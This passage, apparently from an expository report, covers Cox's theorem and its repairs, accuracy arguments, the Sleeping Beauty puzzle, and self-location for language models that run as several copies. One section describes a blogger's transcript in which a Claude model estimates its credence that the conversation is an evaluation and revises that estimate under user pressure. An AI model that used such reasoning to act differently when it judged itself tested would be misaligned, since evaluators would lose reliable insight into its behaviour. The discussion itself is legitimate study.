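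A countable set of plausibilities, such as the fractions, can satisfy the density requirement, but the agent still needs infinitely many propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that this excludes an agent reasoning only about a roll of two dice.

We could instead drop density and assume that, for all numbers, F is associative and S satisfies its two equations. Halpern confirms that the theorem then holds on finite domains. But these assumptions constrain F and S at numbers the agent never uses, and the only reason he can find for them is that they provably hold at some of the numbers it does use. Assuming $S(x) = 1 - x$, as Cox did in 1978, makes both equations for S unnecessary, but it also assumes part of what Cox set out to prove.

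### Adding coin tosses

A more natural way to get density is to have the agent also consider the tosses of a fair coin. If its plausibility function can be extended to a larger domain that includes these tosses, and all of Paris's conditions hold there, then the extended function is isomorphic to a probability, and so is the original.

Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. We can choose 593 of them, then 270 of the 593, then 162 of the 270. The successive plausibilities are 593/1024, 270/593 and 162/270, which are within 0.001 of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 respectively. So the three numbers that Halpern kept in separate groups of states now almost occur in one chain, and more tosses give closer matches. Leonard Savage used a similar extension to justify one of his axioms about preference. Halpern objects that the agent must now have opinions about events it was never interested in, and that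 these opinions must satisfy all the same conditions.

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, propose a weaker requirement, which they call refinability. If some proposition in the agent's model has plausibility $p$, the agent must be able to split any other possible proposition so that one part has plausibility $p$ given the whole. It must also be able to make two such parts "information independent", so that learning one leaves the plausibility of the other unchanged. They argue that whatever process led the agent to assign $p$ to one proposition could lead it to assign $p$ to another.

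Three refinements rule out Halpern's twelve-state function F. Any proposition can be split to give a part with plausibility 11/19, that part can be split to give one with plausibility 5/11, and that one can be split to give one with plausibility 3/5, where each plausibility is given the proposition it was split from. These propositions form a chain, so F would have to be associative for the three numbers, and it isn't. The agent therefore can't refine its model this way without contradicting itself, and Arnborg and Sjödin would reject any such model.

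Refinability and some monotonicity assumptions lead to ordinary probability in models with finitely many plausibility values, but not in infinite models, as the same two researchers showed with their own counterexample. They kept the assumptions and widened the conclusion to allow infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. A lottery over all the whole numbers could then give each ticket the same infinitesimal chance, whereas ordinary probability would have to give each ticket 0. This difference matters little in practice for computers, because every finite model with infinitesimals is equivalent to one without them.

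Terenin and Draper replace the density requirement with repetition. The agent must be able to consider the same situation happening again, and F must give the plausibility of combined outcomes from separate occurrences. Three copies of Halpern's domain can then supply 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 together, and a roll of two dice is no longer a problem. But Cox wanted to derive the rules without appealing to repeated trials, partly because of questions like Hardy's about sums of cubes. It isn't clear what it would mean for that question to come up again with an independent answer.

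Their axioms also seem to have a gap. On a finite domain, the three-valued function that gives 1/2 to everything uncertain, with min as F, satisfies all five axioms as stated but isn't isomorphic to a probability. This holds however often the situation repeats, since a combination of uncertain outcomes is still uncertain and gets 1/2. Their proof rules the function out by using a continuity axiom to derive that F is strictly increasing, but on a finite domain that axiom requires only that a proposition true in more states be no less plausible.

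### One rule for every domain

In the last of Halpern's versions, the agent has a plausibility function on each of many domains and uses the same F and S in all of them. For any three numbers, some domain must contain a chain whose plausibilities are close to them. A single relabelling then turns the plausibilities in every domain into probabilities. Each domain can be finite, but there must be infinitely many domains.

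Halpern thought this version suited the aims of Cox and of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who built a philosophy of statistics on Cox's theorem. He still found the assumption substantial, because it excludes any notion of belief with finitely many gradations. In his 2003 guide to the theorem, Van Horn replies that Halpern never explains why anyone would want only finitely many. He argues that a logic of plausible reasoning would be of little use if it applied to only one domain, just as mathematics would have made little progress if every new subject had needed its own rules of deduction.

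He also argues that a finite domain doesn't limit the agent to finitely many plausibilities. The plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on its half-life, which could have any of a continuum of values before anyone measures it. The plausibility of this single proposition therefore varies with the background information. Halpern's notation omits that information, which makes the number of possible plausibilities look smaller than it is.

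The two authors agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a theory of belief should be judged on one problem or on all the problems an agent might face. Someone designing a program to diagnose twelve engine faults has no obvious reason to care how it would handle dice, so Halpern's doubts are persuasive in that case. They are less persuasive for a system meant to answer questions on any subject.

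### Starting from different assumptions

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, later did without F, S and density altogether. He requires only that plausibility preserve four features of ordinary logic:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of statements that don't mention it.
- Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing.
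- If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

These requirements fix the numbers, up to relabelling. The probability of A given a premise X is the fraction of the truth assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A. If all we know is that the course is muddy or Mudrunner wins, three of the four combinations remain. The course is muddy in two of them, so mud has probability 2/3. To get unequal starting credences, we have to add information to the premise. It could state that exactly one of ten cases holds, that the course is muddy in five, and that Mudrunner wins in three of those five and in one of the other five. That reproduces the gambler's table from the start of the report.

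The plausibility function must depend only on its two explicit arguments, so it can't vary with the subject matter. This is a strong restriction. If the premise is only that the first hundred ravens are black, the next raven is black in half of the remaining truth assignments, so the hundred observations leave its probability of being black at one half. Rudolf Carnap, who developed a logical theory of probability, rejected this uniform distribution over truth assignments. Van Horn answers that the premise should include whatever connects one raven to another.

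The fourth requirement also gives every logically possible state a positive probability. In an online discussion of the theorem, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, one reader called this "a pretty strong assumption". The reply was that an agent whose information doesn't rule out a state has no basis for giving it a probability of 0.

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, extend plausibility from propositions to unknown numbers. The agent assigns each unknown number $X$ a plausible value $PV(X \mid E)$, and this value must follow any change of units:

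$$PV(aX + b \mid E) = a\,PV(X \mid E) + b$$

Someone who estimates a length at 2 metres must also estimate it at 200 centimetres. A proposition is treated as a number, 1 if true and 0 if false. Not-A is then $1 - A$, so by the same requirement its plausibility is 1 minus that of A.

We can now derive the multiplication rule. Suppose a bet pays the unknown amount $X$ if the course is muddy and nothing otherwise. Assume that, for a given credence in mud, the plausible value of the bet depends only on the plausible value of $X$ given mud, which we call $r$. We can then replace $X$ with the fixed amount $r$ without changing the value of the bet. By the rule about units, a bet that pays $r$ on mud is worth $r$ times the plausibility of mud. If $X$ is 1 when Mudrunner wins and 0 when he loses, $r$ is 0.6, and the bet is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

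This proof doesn't use continuity, density or associativity. On propositions, the rule about units requires $F(x, y)$ to be proportional to $x$, so F must be ordinary multiplication, which rules out Halpern's F. But an agent whose values follow this rule already treats them much like prices. An agent that states its credences as odds would break the rule, even though odds are probabilities on another scale. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, defend the rule by comparing plausibility to a point on a line between falsity and truth, whose position doesn't depend on how we number the ends.

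| Repair | What it adds | Applies to a finite domain? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Chains close to every triple of values | No | Needs infinitely many propositions |
| Halpern, equations | F associative and S's equations true everywhere | Yes | Constrains numbers the agent never uses |
| Halpern, coin tosses | An extension that satisfies Paris's conditions | Yes, inside an infinite one | Needs opinions about irrelevant events |
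| Halpern, family | Same F and S everywhere, density across the family | Yes, as one of infinitely many | Excludes finitely many gradations |
| Arnborg and Sjödin | Any plausibility can recur anywhere | Yes | Every model must allow refinement |
| Terenin and Draper | Situations can repeat | Yes, if F is strictly increasing | Unclear for questions that arise only once |
| Van Horn (2017) | Four features of ordinary logic | Yes | All information must be in the premise |
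| Dupré and Tipler | Values for unknown numbers that follow units | Yes | Values already behave like prices |

### A network with finitely many output values

Halpern didn't say why an agent would have only finitely many gradations of belief, but a digital computer can represent only finitely many. A common format stores each number in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different values. Near 3/19, neighbouring values are about 15 billionths apart. Halpern's two plausibilities, 3/19 and $(3-\delta)/19$, differ by less than two ten-billionths, so the format would round both to the same number, and a network that used it could not represent the conflict in his example.

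But rounding creates its own conflicts. Suppose a system multiplies correctly but rounds every result to two decimal places, and must combine 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6. Combining the first two gives 0.1575, which rounds to 0.16, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.096, which rounds to 0.10. Combining the last two first gives 0.27, and multiplying by 0.35 gives 0.0945, which rounds to 0.09. The results differ, so this F isn't associative. The same thing happens in the last digits of any fixed format.

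A finite set of values also runs out eventually, because if F is strictly increasing, each further toss of a coin must lower the plausibility that every toss so far has landed heads. In the 32-bit format the smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$, so 150 heads in a row get a probability of 0. Programs can postpone this by storing logarithms, but the number of representable logarithms is also finite. Strictly speaking, then, no digital system meets Paris's conditions, and none can keep refining its model forever, which Arnborg and Sjödin require.

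Even so, a language model is better described by a family of finite domains than by a single small one. A prompt can ask about a horse race together with one coin toss, or ten, or fifty, up to the length of text the model can process. Each prompt sets up its own finite domain, and the same weights produce the answers in all of them. This is close to the family of domains in Halpern's last version, which doesn't require the network to assign plausibilities to every possible coin toss at once. Van Horn's 2017 theorem fits less well because it requires the premise to contain all relevant information, and much of a network's information is in its weights rather than the prompt.

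The fit is only approximate because a limit on prompt length makes the family of domains finite, so its chains can come close to every triple of values, but not arbitrarily close. Applying the result to a network would require a theorem showing that a system that nearly satisfies the assumptions is nearly isomorphic to a probability, with a bound on the error. Halpern's conjecture about closeness was of this kind, but he didn't make it precise.

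Sharing weights across prompts doesn't guarantee the same F across prompts either. Suppose a model gives plausibility 0.5 to a muddy course and 0.6 to a win for Mudrunner given mud. In another prompt, it gives 0.5 to a patient having an infection and 0.6 to a fever given the infection. If there is a single F, "muddy and Mudrunner wins" must get the same plausibility as "infection and fever". If the model gives 0.3 to one and 0.4 to the other, there is no single F, and no relabelling will turn its answers into probabilities. Testing for this takes only matching pairs of prompts, though the tester would have to allow for answers that shift with the wording of the question. Comparing propositions with their negations in a similar way tests for a single S.

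This test is more lenient than checking the answers against the probability rules. A model that always reports the square of a coherent credence might report 0.25 for mud, 0.36 for a win given mud, and 0.09 for both. It would pass, because its F and S are the same everywhere, and taking square roots recovers the probabilities. But it would also report 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails. If it treated these numbers as prices, it would sell tickets on both for a total of 0.50 and then have to pay out 1. So a network that passes may still need its numbers converted to probabilities before anyone bets or acts on them.

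### Davis's objection

Davis (2013) argues in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that even if a network passed every such test, we would learn little about whether its beliefs are any good. Cox's theorem and its relatives show only that some probabilistic model fits a rational agent's beliefs, not that a useful one does. A general model of $k$ propositions has $2^k - 1$ independent numbers, so forty propositions need about a trillion. Useful models need far fewer because they assume that most propositions are independent of most others, but the theorems don't support that assumption.

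In one of his examples, a job interview includes a ten-question exam with a pass mark of five. Employers hire 90 percent of those who pass and reject 90 percent of those who fail. The rule "predict an offer if the score is at least five" is right 90 percent of the time and involves no probabilities. A probabilistic network that links each answer directly to the hiring decision has 1,024 numbers to learn and would need about a million exams to do so accurately. A compact probabilistic model also exists, but we can write it down only because we already know the simple rule.

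Davis also shows that two coherent models can give very different answers from the same evidence. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the Catholic Church sees photographs of priests, all of them men, and must estimate the probability that all 400,000 priests are male. One model starts with credence 0.1 that all are male and 0.1 that all are female, and spreads the rest evenly over the fractions in between. After eleven photographs, the credence that all are male is 0.6. If the model instead treats each priest as an independent coin toss, the credence after eleven photographs is $2^{-399{,}989}$.

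The coin-toss model is absurd for priests but about right for babies born in Brazil last year, and the theorems don't determine which model to use in each case. The exception is Van Horn's 2017 theorem, which yields the coin-toss model if the premise contains nothing that connects one priest to another. Using the wrong model here would be more irrational, in the everyday sense, than many violations of the probability rules.

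Defenders of Cox can accept all this, since coherence was never supposed to guarantee accuracy. Davis grants that someone with a well-founded probabilistic model will generally do better to apply the standard rules to it than to manipulate its numbers in some other way. He objects to the further claim that, because of the theorems, AI researchers should build probabilistic models and ignore other kinds.

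### Accuracy instead of density

For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible state. This gives an argument for the probability rules that needs neither bets nor a density assumption. The philosopher James Joyce published a version in 1998, and in 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved a more general result for finitely many propositions and a wide class of accuracy measures.

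Suppose someone has credence 0.3 that Mudrunner will win and 0.5 that the course will be muddy and Mudrunner will win. This is incoherent because the second proposition implies the first. Changing both credences to 0.4 lowers the sum of squared distances from the truth in every case:

| What happens | Inaccuracy of 0.3 and 0.5 | Inaccuracy of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mudrunner wins on mud | 0.74 | 0.72 |
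| Mudrunner wins on a dry course | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Mudrunner loses | 0.34 | 0.32 |

We can see why this always works by plotting the credence in a win on a horizontal axis and the credence in a win on mud on a vertical one. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Coherent pairs of credences are weighted averages of these points, so they fill the triangle between them. The point (0.3, 0.5) lies outside, and the nearest point of the triangle is (0.4, 0.4). Moving from an outside point to the nearest point of a triangle always brings us closer to all three corners. With more propositions the triangle becomes a solid with more corners in more dimensions, but the reasoning is the same, and it requires no minimum number of propositions.

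In this simple form, though, the argument does not apply to Halpern's agent. Its plausibilities given all twelve states come from a single set of weights, so they form an ordinary probability distribution, and nothing dominates them. The conflict appears only in its conditional plausibilities. De Finetti had already dealt with these by deriving the multiplication rule from a quadratic penalty, as Dupré and Tipler note. The penalty for a credence in A given B applies only if B is true. Halpern's agent has credences in state 10 given its group, in "10 or 11" given the group, and in state 10 given "10 or 11". Because of Halpern's $\delta$, the first is not the product of the other two, so some small change to the three credences lowers the total penalty in each of the states 10, 11 and 12.

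The conclusion depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Suppose three horses are running and we add up the plain distances between credences and truth values instead of the squared ones. Credence 1/3 in each horse then gives an inaccuracy of 4/3 whichever wins, while credence 0 in each, which is incoherent, gives only 1. Predd and colleagues exclude such measures by requiring that every coherent agent expect its own credences to be more accurate than any others. Plain distance fails this test because an agent with credence 1/3 in each horse would expect credences of 0 to be more accurate. But a critic can object that a requirement designed to protect coherent credences favours coherence from the start.

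Language models usually learn to predict the next piece of text by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually came next, a measure that passes this test. Their probabilities for the next piece of text also sum to 1 by construction, apart from rounding. Neither fact makes their answers to separate questions consistent, so a model can still give one of the two propositions about Mudrunner a probability of 0.3 in one conversation and the other a probability of 0.5 in another conversation.

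### A fixed set of propositions

All these arguments, including the one from accuracy, assume that the agent's propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not" in which each proposition is either true or false in every possible state. Terenin and Draper credit the philosopher Mark Colyvan with pointing out that Cox's theorem can fail when a proposition and its negation don't exhaust the possibilities.

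This assumption faces other problems when an agent reasons about its own situation. In the family version we can treat "this conversation is a test" as a different proposition in each prompt, which keeps every domain Boolean. But the question of which of several conversations the network is in spans domains, and a shared F and S don't determine how it should divide its credence among them. Claims about the network's own credence are harder still. If a sentence is true exactly when the network gives it a credence below 1/2, changing the credence can change whether the sentence is true. The accuracy argument holds the truth fixed while comparing credences, so it can't compare credences in such a sentence.

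## Sleeping Beauty and models that run as several copies

When several conversations run on the same weights and look alike from the inside, a network has to divide its credence among them. Philosophers usually test rules for doing this on a puzzle with one person and at most two wakings. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and every waking feels the same. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

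### One third or one half

When Beauty wakes, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Adam Elga, who brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention in 2000, argued that she should give each situation a credence of 1/3. If the coin landed tails, nothing she can observe favours Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. If she is then told that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday whatever the coin does and could just as well toss the fair coin that night. The two Monday situations therefore deserve equal credence too. This makes all three equal, and because the coin lands heads in only one of them, her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

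David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty had credence 1/2 in heads on Sunday, and she knew that she would wake whichever way the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. The other half is split evenly between the two tails situations. If she then learns that it is Monday, Bayes' rule gives

$$c(\text{heads} \mid \text{Monday}) = \frac{1 \times 1/2}{1 \times 1/2 + 1/2 \times 1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

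| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Both answers have awkward consequences. On Lewis's answer, if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty can know that the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed, and still have credence 2/3 that it will land heads. On Elga's answer, the number of wakings can outweigh strong evidence. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) describes a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads and 9,900 wakings if it lands tails. Beauty goes to sleep with credence 0.99 in heads and wakes with credence 0.99 in tails, although she already knew that she would wake.

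Some philosophers, known as double halfers, hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 before and after she learns that it is Monday. This avoids both consequences, but it means that she doesn't condition on "today is Monday", since conditioning would raise her credence to 2/3.

### Why conditioning gives no verdict

We can't settle the matter by conditioning Beauty's Sunday credences on what she learns when she wakes, because on Sunday she is certain that today is not Monday, and conditioning can never raise a credence of 0. She also can't carry her Sunday credences forward with the date adjusted, because after the drug she doesn't know how far to adjust it.

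We could leave out the day and condition only on propositions whose truth doesn't change. The obvious candidate is "Beauty wakes at least once", which was certain on Sunday, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Someone who favours 1/3 will answer that her evidence also includes the fact that she is awake now. The rule doesn't determine which description of her evidence is correct.

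The reflection principle, which requires an agent to defer to its own future credences, supports a credence of 1/2 in heads. If Beauty accepts Elga's answer of 1/3, she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, but it is 1/2 now. This violates even van Fraassen's looser version of the principle, because 1/2 lies outside the range of credences she expects to have. Briggs's repaired principle doesn't apply to her, because she knows she won't reach 1/3 by conditioning.

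One could also explain the mismatch by saying that, between Sunday and Monday, Beauty loses information about what day it is. A variation in *Replies to commentators* is a problem for this explanation. Beauty arrives at the laboratory without knowing whether it is Saturday or Sunday, so she never had that information to lose, but a defender of 1/3 still wants her credence to drop from 1/2 to 1/3. A possible answer is that she did know the experiment hadn't started, which is relevant information about the time.

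### Agents that do not know the time

Halpern, who first presented his analysis in 2004, attributes the problem to Beauty's lack of a clock rather than to her amnesia. In a version without the drug, an agent sees a coin tossed but doesn't see how it lands. The experiment ends after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails, and the agent doesn't notice time passing. This agent forgets nothing but still faces the same question as Beauty.

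He models such cases with complete histories, such as "heads, one waking", and the moments within them. The agent starts with a probability for each history and needs credences for the moments it can't tell apart. An agent that knows the time never confuses two moments of the same history, so each moment can take over the probability of its history, rescaled to sum to 1. Without a clock, one history may contain several moments that look the same, and there are at least two ways to proceed. The approach Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle gives each history its own probability and divides it among those moments. Elga's approach gives every moment the full probability of its history and then rescales. Let $p_r$ be the probability of history $r$, and $n_r$ the number of moments in it that the agent might be in. The credence in history $r$, if $n_r$ is not zero, is then

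$$\text{Halpern–Tuttle: } \frac{p_r}{\sum_s p_s} \qquad\qquad \text{Elga: } \frac{n_r\, p_r}{\sum_s n_s\, p_s}$$

where the sums run over the histories that contain at least one such moment. The two formulas agree whenever all these histories contain the same number of such moments. In Beauty's case the numbers are 1 and 2, and the formulas give 1/2 and 1/3 for heads.

Halpern proves that if an agent forgets nothing and uses the Halpern–Tuttle rule, it updates its credences in histories by conditioning, and its present credences are weighted averages of the credences it may have later. Elga's rule lacks both properties. The theorem covers only credences about which history is actual, not credences about what time it is.

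He also finds a gap in Elga's argument. Elga equates Beauty's credence in heads on the supposition that it is Monday with her credence after learning that it is Monday. To see how these can differ, we have to include histories in which she might actually learn it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone tells her on Monday what day it is. If someone does, one moment remains in each history, and both rules give heads 1/2. If nobody does, the Halpern–Tuttle rule, with equal shares for the moments within a history, gives heads 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday. So someone who follows this rule can agree with Elga about what Beauty should believe after hearing the date, and still reject 1/3. (Halpern puts her overall credence in heads when nobody tells her at 1/2. His rule in fact gives 0.47, because she might be waking on Tuesday after a Monday on which someone did tell her.)

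An agent that is unsure of the time can violate the martingale property even when it forgets nothing and the two rules agree. In an example from John Collins, a prisoner has two clocks that run at the correct speed but differ by an hour, and he has credence 1/2 in each being right. His jailers will turn the light off at midnight if a fair coin landed heads. If the earlier clock is right, then at the true 11:30 his clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is still on. This rules out the combination of heads with the later clock being right and leaves three equally likely combinations, so his credence in heads is 1/3. If the later clock is right, then at the true 11:30 his clocks read 10:30 and 11:30. The light would be on whichever way the coin landed, so his credence in heads is 1/2.

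The prisoner's credence in heads at 11:30 will therefore be 1/3 or 1/2. These average to 5/12, but his credence now is 1/2. Halpern answers that the prisoner should trust all the later beliefs he can recognize, but that he can't recognize "my belief at 11:30" because he won't know when it is 11:30. If the prisoner instead knows the true time and is unsure only which clock the jailer uses, his credence at 11:30 has a 3/4 chance of being 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of being 1, which gives an average of 1/2. A language model that has to guess today's date may be in the position of the prisoner without a reliable clock.

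### Betting on the coin

Christopher Hitchcock (2004) constructed a Dutch book against a Beauty who has credence 1/2 in heads when she wakes. The bookmaker needs no more information than she has, because he can offer the same bet every time she wakes.

| Beauty's gain or loss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday, pays \$15 for a ticket worth \$30 on tails | −15 | +15 |
| At each waking, pays \$10 for a ticket worth \$20 on heads | +10 | −10 twice |
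| Total | −5 | −5 |

Halpern replies with a Dutch book against credence 1/3. On Sunday, Beauty pays \$15 for a ticket that pays \$30 if the coin lands heads. At each waking she can pay \$20 for a ticket that pays \$30 if it lands tails, but the bookmaker settles this bet only once, at the end of the experiment, however often she accepts it. If the coin lands heads, she gains \$15 and loses \$20, and if it lands tails, she loses \$15 and gains \$10, so she loses \$5 either way.

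In Hitchcock's betting argument each waking counts once, while in Halpern's each experiment counts once. Long-run frequencies don't settle which to use, because the coin lands heads in half of all experiments, but only a third of all wakings occur in those experiments. Accuracy doesn't settle it either, since Beauty's best credence in heads is 1/3 if we add up its squared error over all wakings, and 1/2 if we first average the error within each experiment.

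Whether Beauty would accept these bets also depends on how she makes decisions. A causal decision theorist counts only what her present choice brings about. An evidential decision theorist also treats her choice as a sign of what she does at any other waking, when she has the same information and will presumably reason the same way. Hitchcock's ticket on heads then has these expected values for her:

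| Credence in heads | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $\frac12 \times 10 - \frac12 \times 10 = 0$ | $\frac12 \times 10 - \frac12 \times 20 = -5$ |
| 1/3 | $\frac13 \times 10 - \frac23 \times 10 \approx -3.33$ | $\frac13 \times 10 - \frac23 \times 20 = -10$ |

Only the causal Beauty with credence 1/2 considers the ticket fair and falls into Hitchcock's trap. An evidential Beauty with credence 1/3 has the opposite problem, because she counts the second waking once in her credence and again in her decision. Suppose each waking offers her a bet that gains \$5 on tails and loses \$20 on heads. She values accepting at $\frac23 \times 10 - \frac13 \times 20 = 0$ and accepts. If she also made a Sunday bet that wins \$15 on heads and loses \$15 on tails, she loses \$5 in total either way. A causal Beauty with credence 1/3 would refuse the waking bet. She can also answer Halpern's Dutch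 book, because if she expects to accept his ticket at both wakings, accepting it now adds nothing on tails, so she should refuse.

In 2010, Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should answer 1/3 and evidential decision theorists 1/2. On this view, we can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets unless we know her decision theory. In 2015, Vincent Conitzer disputed the claim about evidential decision theorists by describing a variant of the puzzle in which they lose money whichever answer they give. His argument requires that Beauty's choice at one waking be evidence about her choices at other wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, for example because the rooms have different colours. An evidential decision theorist can avoid the loss by denying this, but it is hard to explain why Beauty's choice in a white room would not be evidence about her choice in a black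 one.

### One copy or nine

A language model with no memory across conversations is in much the same position as Beauty. Suppose that either one copy of it is running or nine are, that it has credence 1/2 in each hypothesis before considering its own position, and that all the copies read the same text. Elga's rule multiplies each hypothesis by its number of copies:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 9} = 0.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 9}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 9} = 0.9$$

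The Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves both at 0.5. If nine copies are running, it divides that hypothesis's 0.5 among them.

These rules correspond to two assumptions in the wider literature on reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent reasons as if it were randomly drawn from all the observers that might exist, each weighted by the probability of the hypothesis on which it exists. The agent's own existence is therefore evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent takes its existence for granted and, for each hypothesis, reasons as if it were randomly drawn from the observers in its reference class that exist if that hypothesis is true. The reference class is the set of observers the agent considers itself a random member of.

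The two assumptions also give different results if the model learns that it is copy number 1, which exists on both hypotheses. Under self-indication, the model had spread its 0.9 credence in nine copies evenly over them, so 0.1 belongs to copy number 1, and the two hypotheses are now equally likely. Under self-sampling, the model was certain to be copy number 1 if there is one copy and had a 1/9 chance if there are nine, so its credence that only one copy is running rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Lewis's Beauty likewise becomes more confident of heads on hearing that it is Monday. By the same reasoning, our early position in human history is evidence that not many more people will live, which is the Doomsday argument. Self-indication blocks that argument but implies that a "presumptuous philosopher" should be almost certain, without observing the universe, that it contains vast numbers of observers.

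Self-sampling also depends on the reference class. Suppose ninety copies of another model are running under either hypothesis and also belong to the class. The chance that a random member is a copy of this model is then 1/91 if one copy is running and 9/99 if nine are. After learning which model it is, the agent should give the hypotheses probabilities of about 0.11 and 0.89, nearly the same as under self-indication. There is no agreed way to choose the class.

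In practice, conversations usually begin with different texts. Suppose any given conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of opening with the exact words this copy is reading. The chance that at least one conversation opens with them is one in a million if one is running and almost nine in a million if nine are. Conditioning on the fact that at least one did gives a probability of about 0.1 that one is running and 0.9 that nine are, without any assumption about self-location. A defender of self-sampling can reply that the evidence concerns this conversation, which had the same one-in-a-million chance of opening this way in either case. The two sides therefore still disagree, now about what the model has learned.

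### A transcript with a Claude model

In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, the blogger sphelps (2026) put a question of this kind to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, in a session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. sphelps asked for the model's credence that the conversation was part of an evaluation rather than ordinary use, not for a credence about the number of copies.

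The model first put the probability that it was being evaluated at about 0.35. It started from a prior of 5 to 10 percent and treated the question itself as the strongest evidence for an evaluation, since ordinary users rarely ask such things. The files on the user's computer, including notes about a laptop that had trouble going to sleep, were evidence against an evaluation because they would have taken a lot of work to fake.

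sphelps then asked for the credence in three altered versions of the conversation. The model gave 0.65 if the user's email address belonged to Anthropic, 0.55 if there were no files from earlier work, and 0.10 if the conversation had begun with twenty turns of debugging. The same message introduced the self-indication assumption and argued that evaluation prompts of this kind outnumber ordinary ones by orders of magnitude. The model guessed that there were between 1,000 and 100,000 such evaluation prompts a year and between 10 and 100 ordinary ones, which it turned into a naive credence of 0.999. It rejected that figure because few evaluations would come with such a detailed history, and settled on 0.45.

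sphelps reads this as a model that found a flaw in its own reasoning and corrected it. There are reasons to doubt that. The user had supplied the argument and invited the model to admit that it had been overconfident or underconfident, so the change may have been a response to pressure. The first answer had also already used the fact that such questions are typical of evaluations, and raising the credence because evaluations contain so many of them may count the same evidence twice.

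The exchange also does not test self-indication against self-sampling. If the model takes the numbers of both kinds of conversation as known, it has only one hypothesis about how many there are, and both assumptions give 0.999 when credence is spread equally over the conversations with this prompt. The frequencies were guesses, and it isn't clear whether a blogger's private experiment counts as an evaluation, so neither 0.35 nor 0.45 can be checked against the truth. This single conversation shows only that a current model can produce such reasoning when asked.

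### Adlam's objection

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that copies with the same evidence deserve equal credence. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that nothing makes this assignment more rational than any other. Someone who wakes up without an alarm may wonder what time it is, but biological processes determined when they woke, and their credences can reflect what they know about those processes. Adlam calls this uncertainty only superficially self-locating. Purely self-locating uncertainty remains when all the facts about the world are settled. In an example from Lewis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two gods know everything about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of them he is. A model that knows nine identical copies are running and wonders which one it is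 has the same kind of uncertainty, since no process placed it in one copy rather than another.

Adlam first considers practical reasons. Suppose that five copies of a sleeping person receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and food in proportion, so that after a year they differ in weight. Each must bet on her own number before she can check. They think alike, so they will all bet the same way. If they want the most winning copies, they should bet on 1. But if they care about copies in proportion to their mass, and mass is proportional to the numbers, they should bet on 10, since that copy has 10/18 of the total. In general, if $c_i$ is how much they care about copy $i$'s winnings, they should bet as if their credences were

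$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The goal completely determines the purely self-locating credences, so experiments can't correct them. With an ordinary coin, someone who has decided to maximize their winnings still has to find out how often it lands heads. Adlam concludes that, as far as action is concerned, purely self-locating credences only reflect how much we care about each copy. In an example from *Questioning Self-Location*, one of seven duplicates will die soon after the experiment, and all seven could reasonably bet in a way that ignores her winnings. An operator who runs nine copies of a model and keeps only one answer might weight the copies just as unequally.

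On reasons connected with truth, Adlam points out that equal credence requires deciding what counts as one possibility. We don't give "one" and "not one" a probability of 1/2 each when someone throws a die, because we know something about how people throw dice, but with copies there is no comparable process to examine. David Builes defends equal credence by arguing that nothing could favour one copy over another. Adlam answers that balanced reasons support equal credences, but the absence of any possible reason doesn't support any particular credences. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had already objected that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk by treating not knowing as if it were knowing that the chances are equal.

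Builes also argues that unequal credences create a strange disagreement. If I am more confident of being copy 1 than copy 2, so is my duplicate, and we can't both be copy 1. Adlam accepts this disagreement and thinks neither of us is making a mistake.

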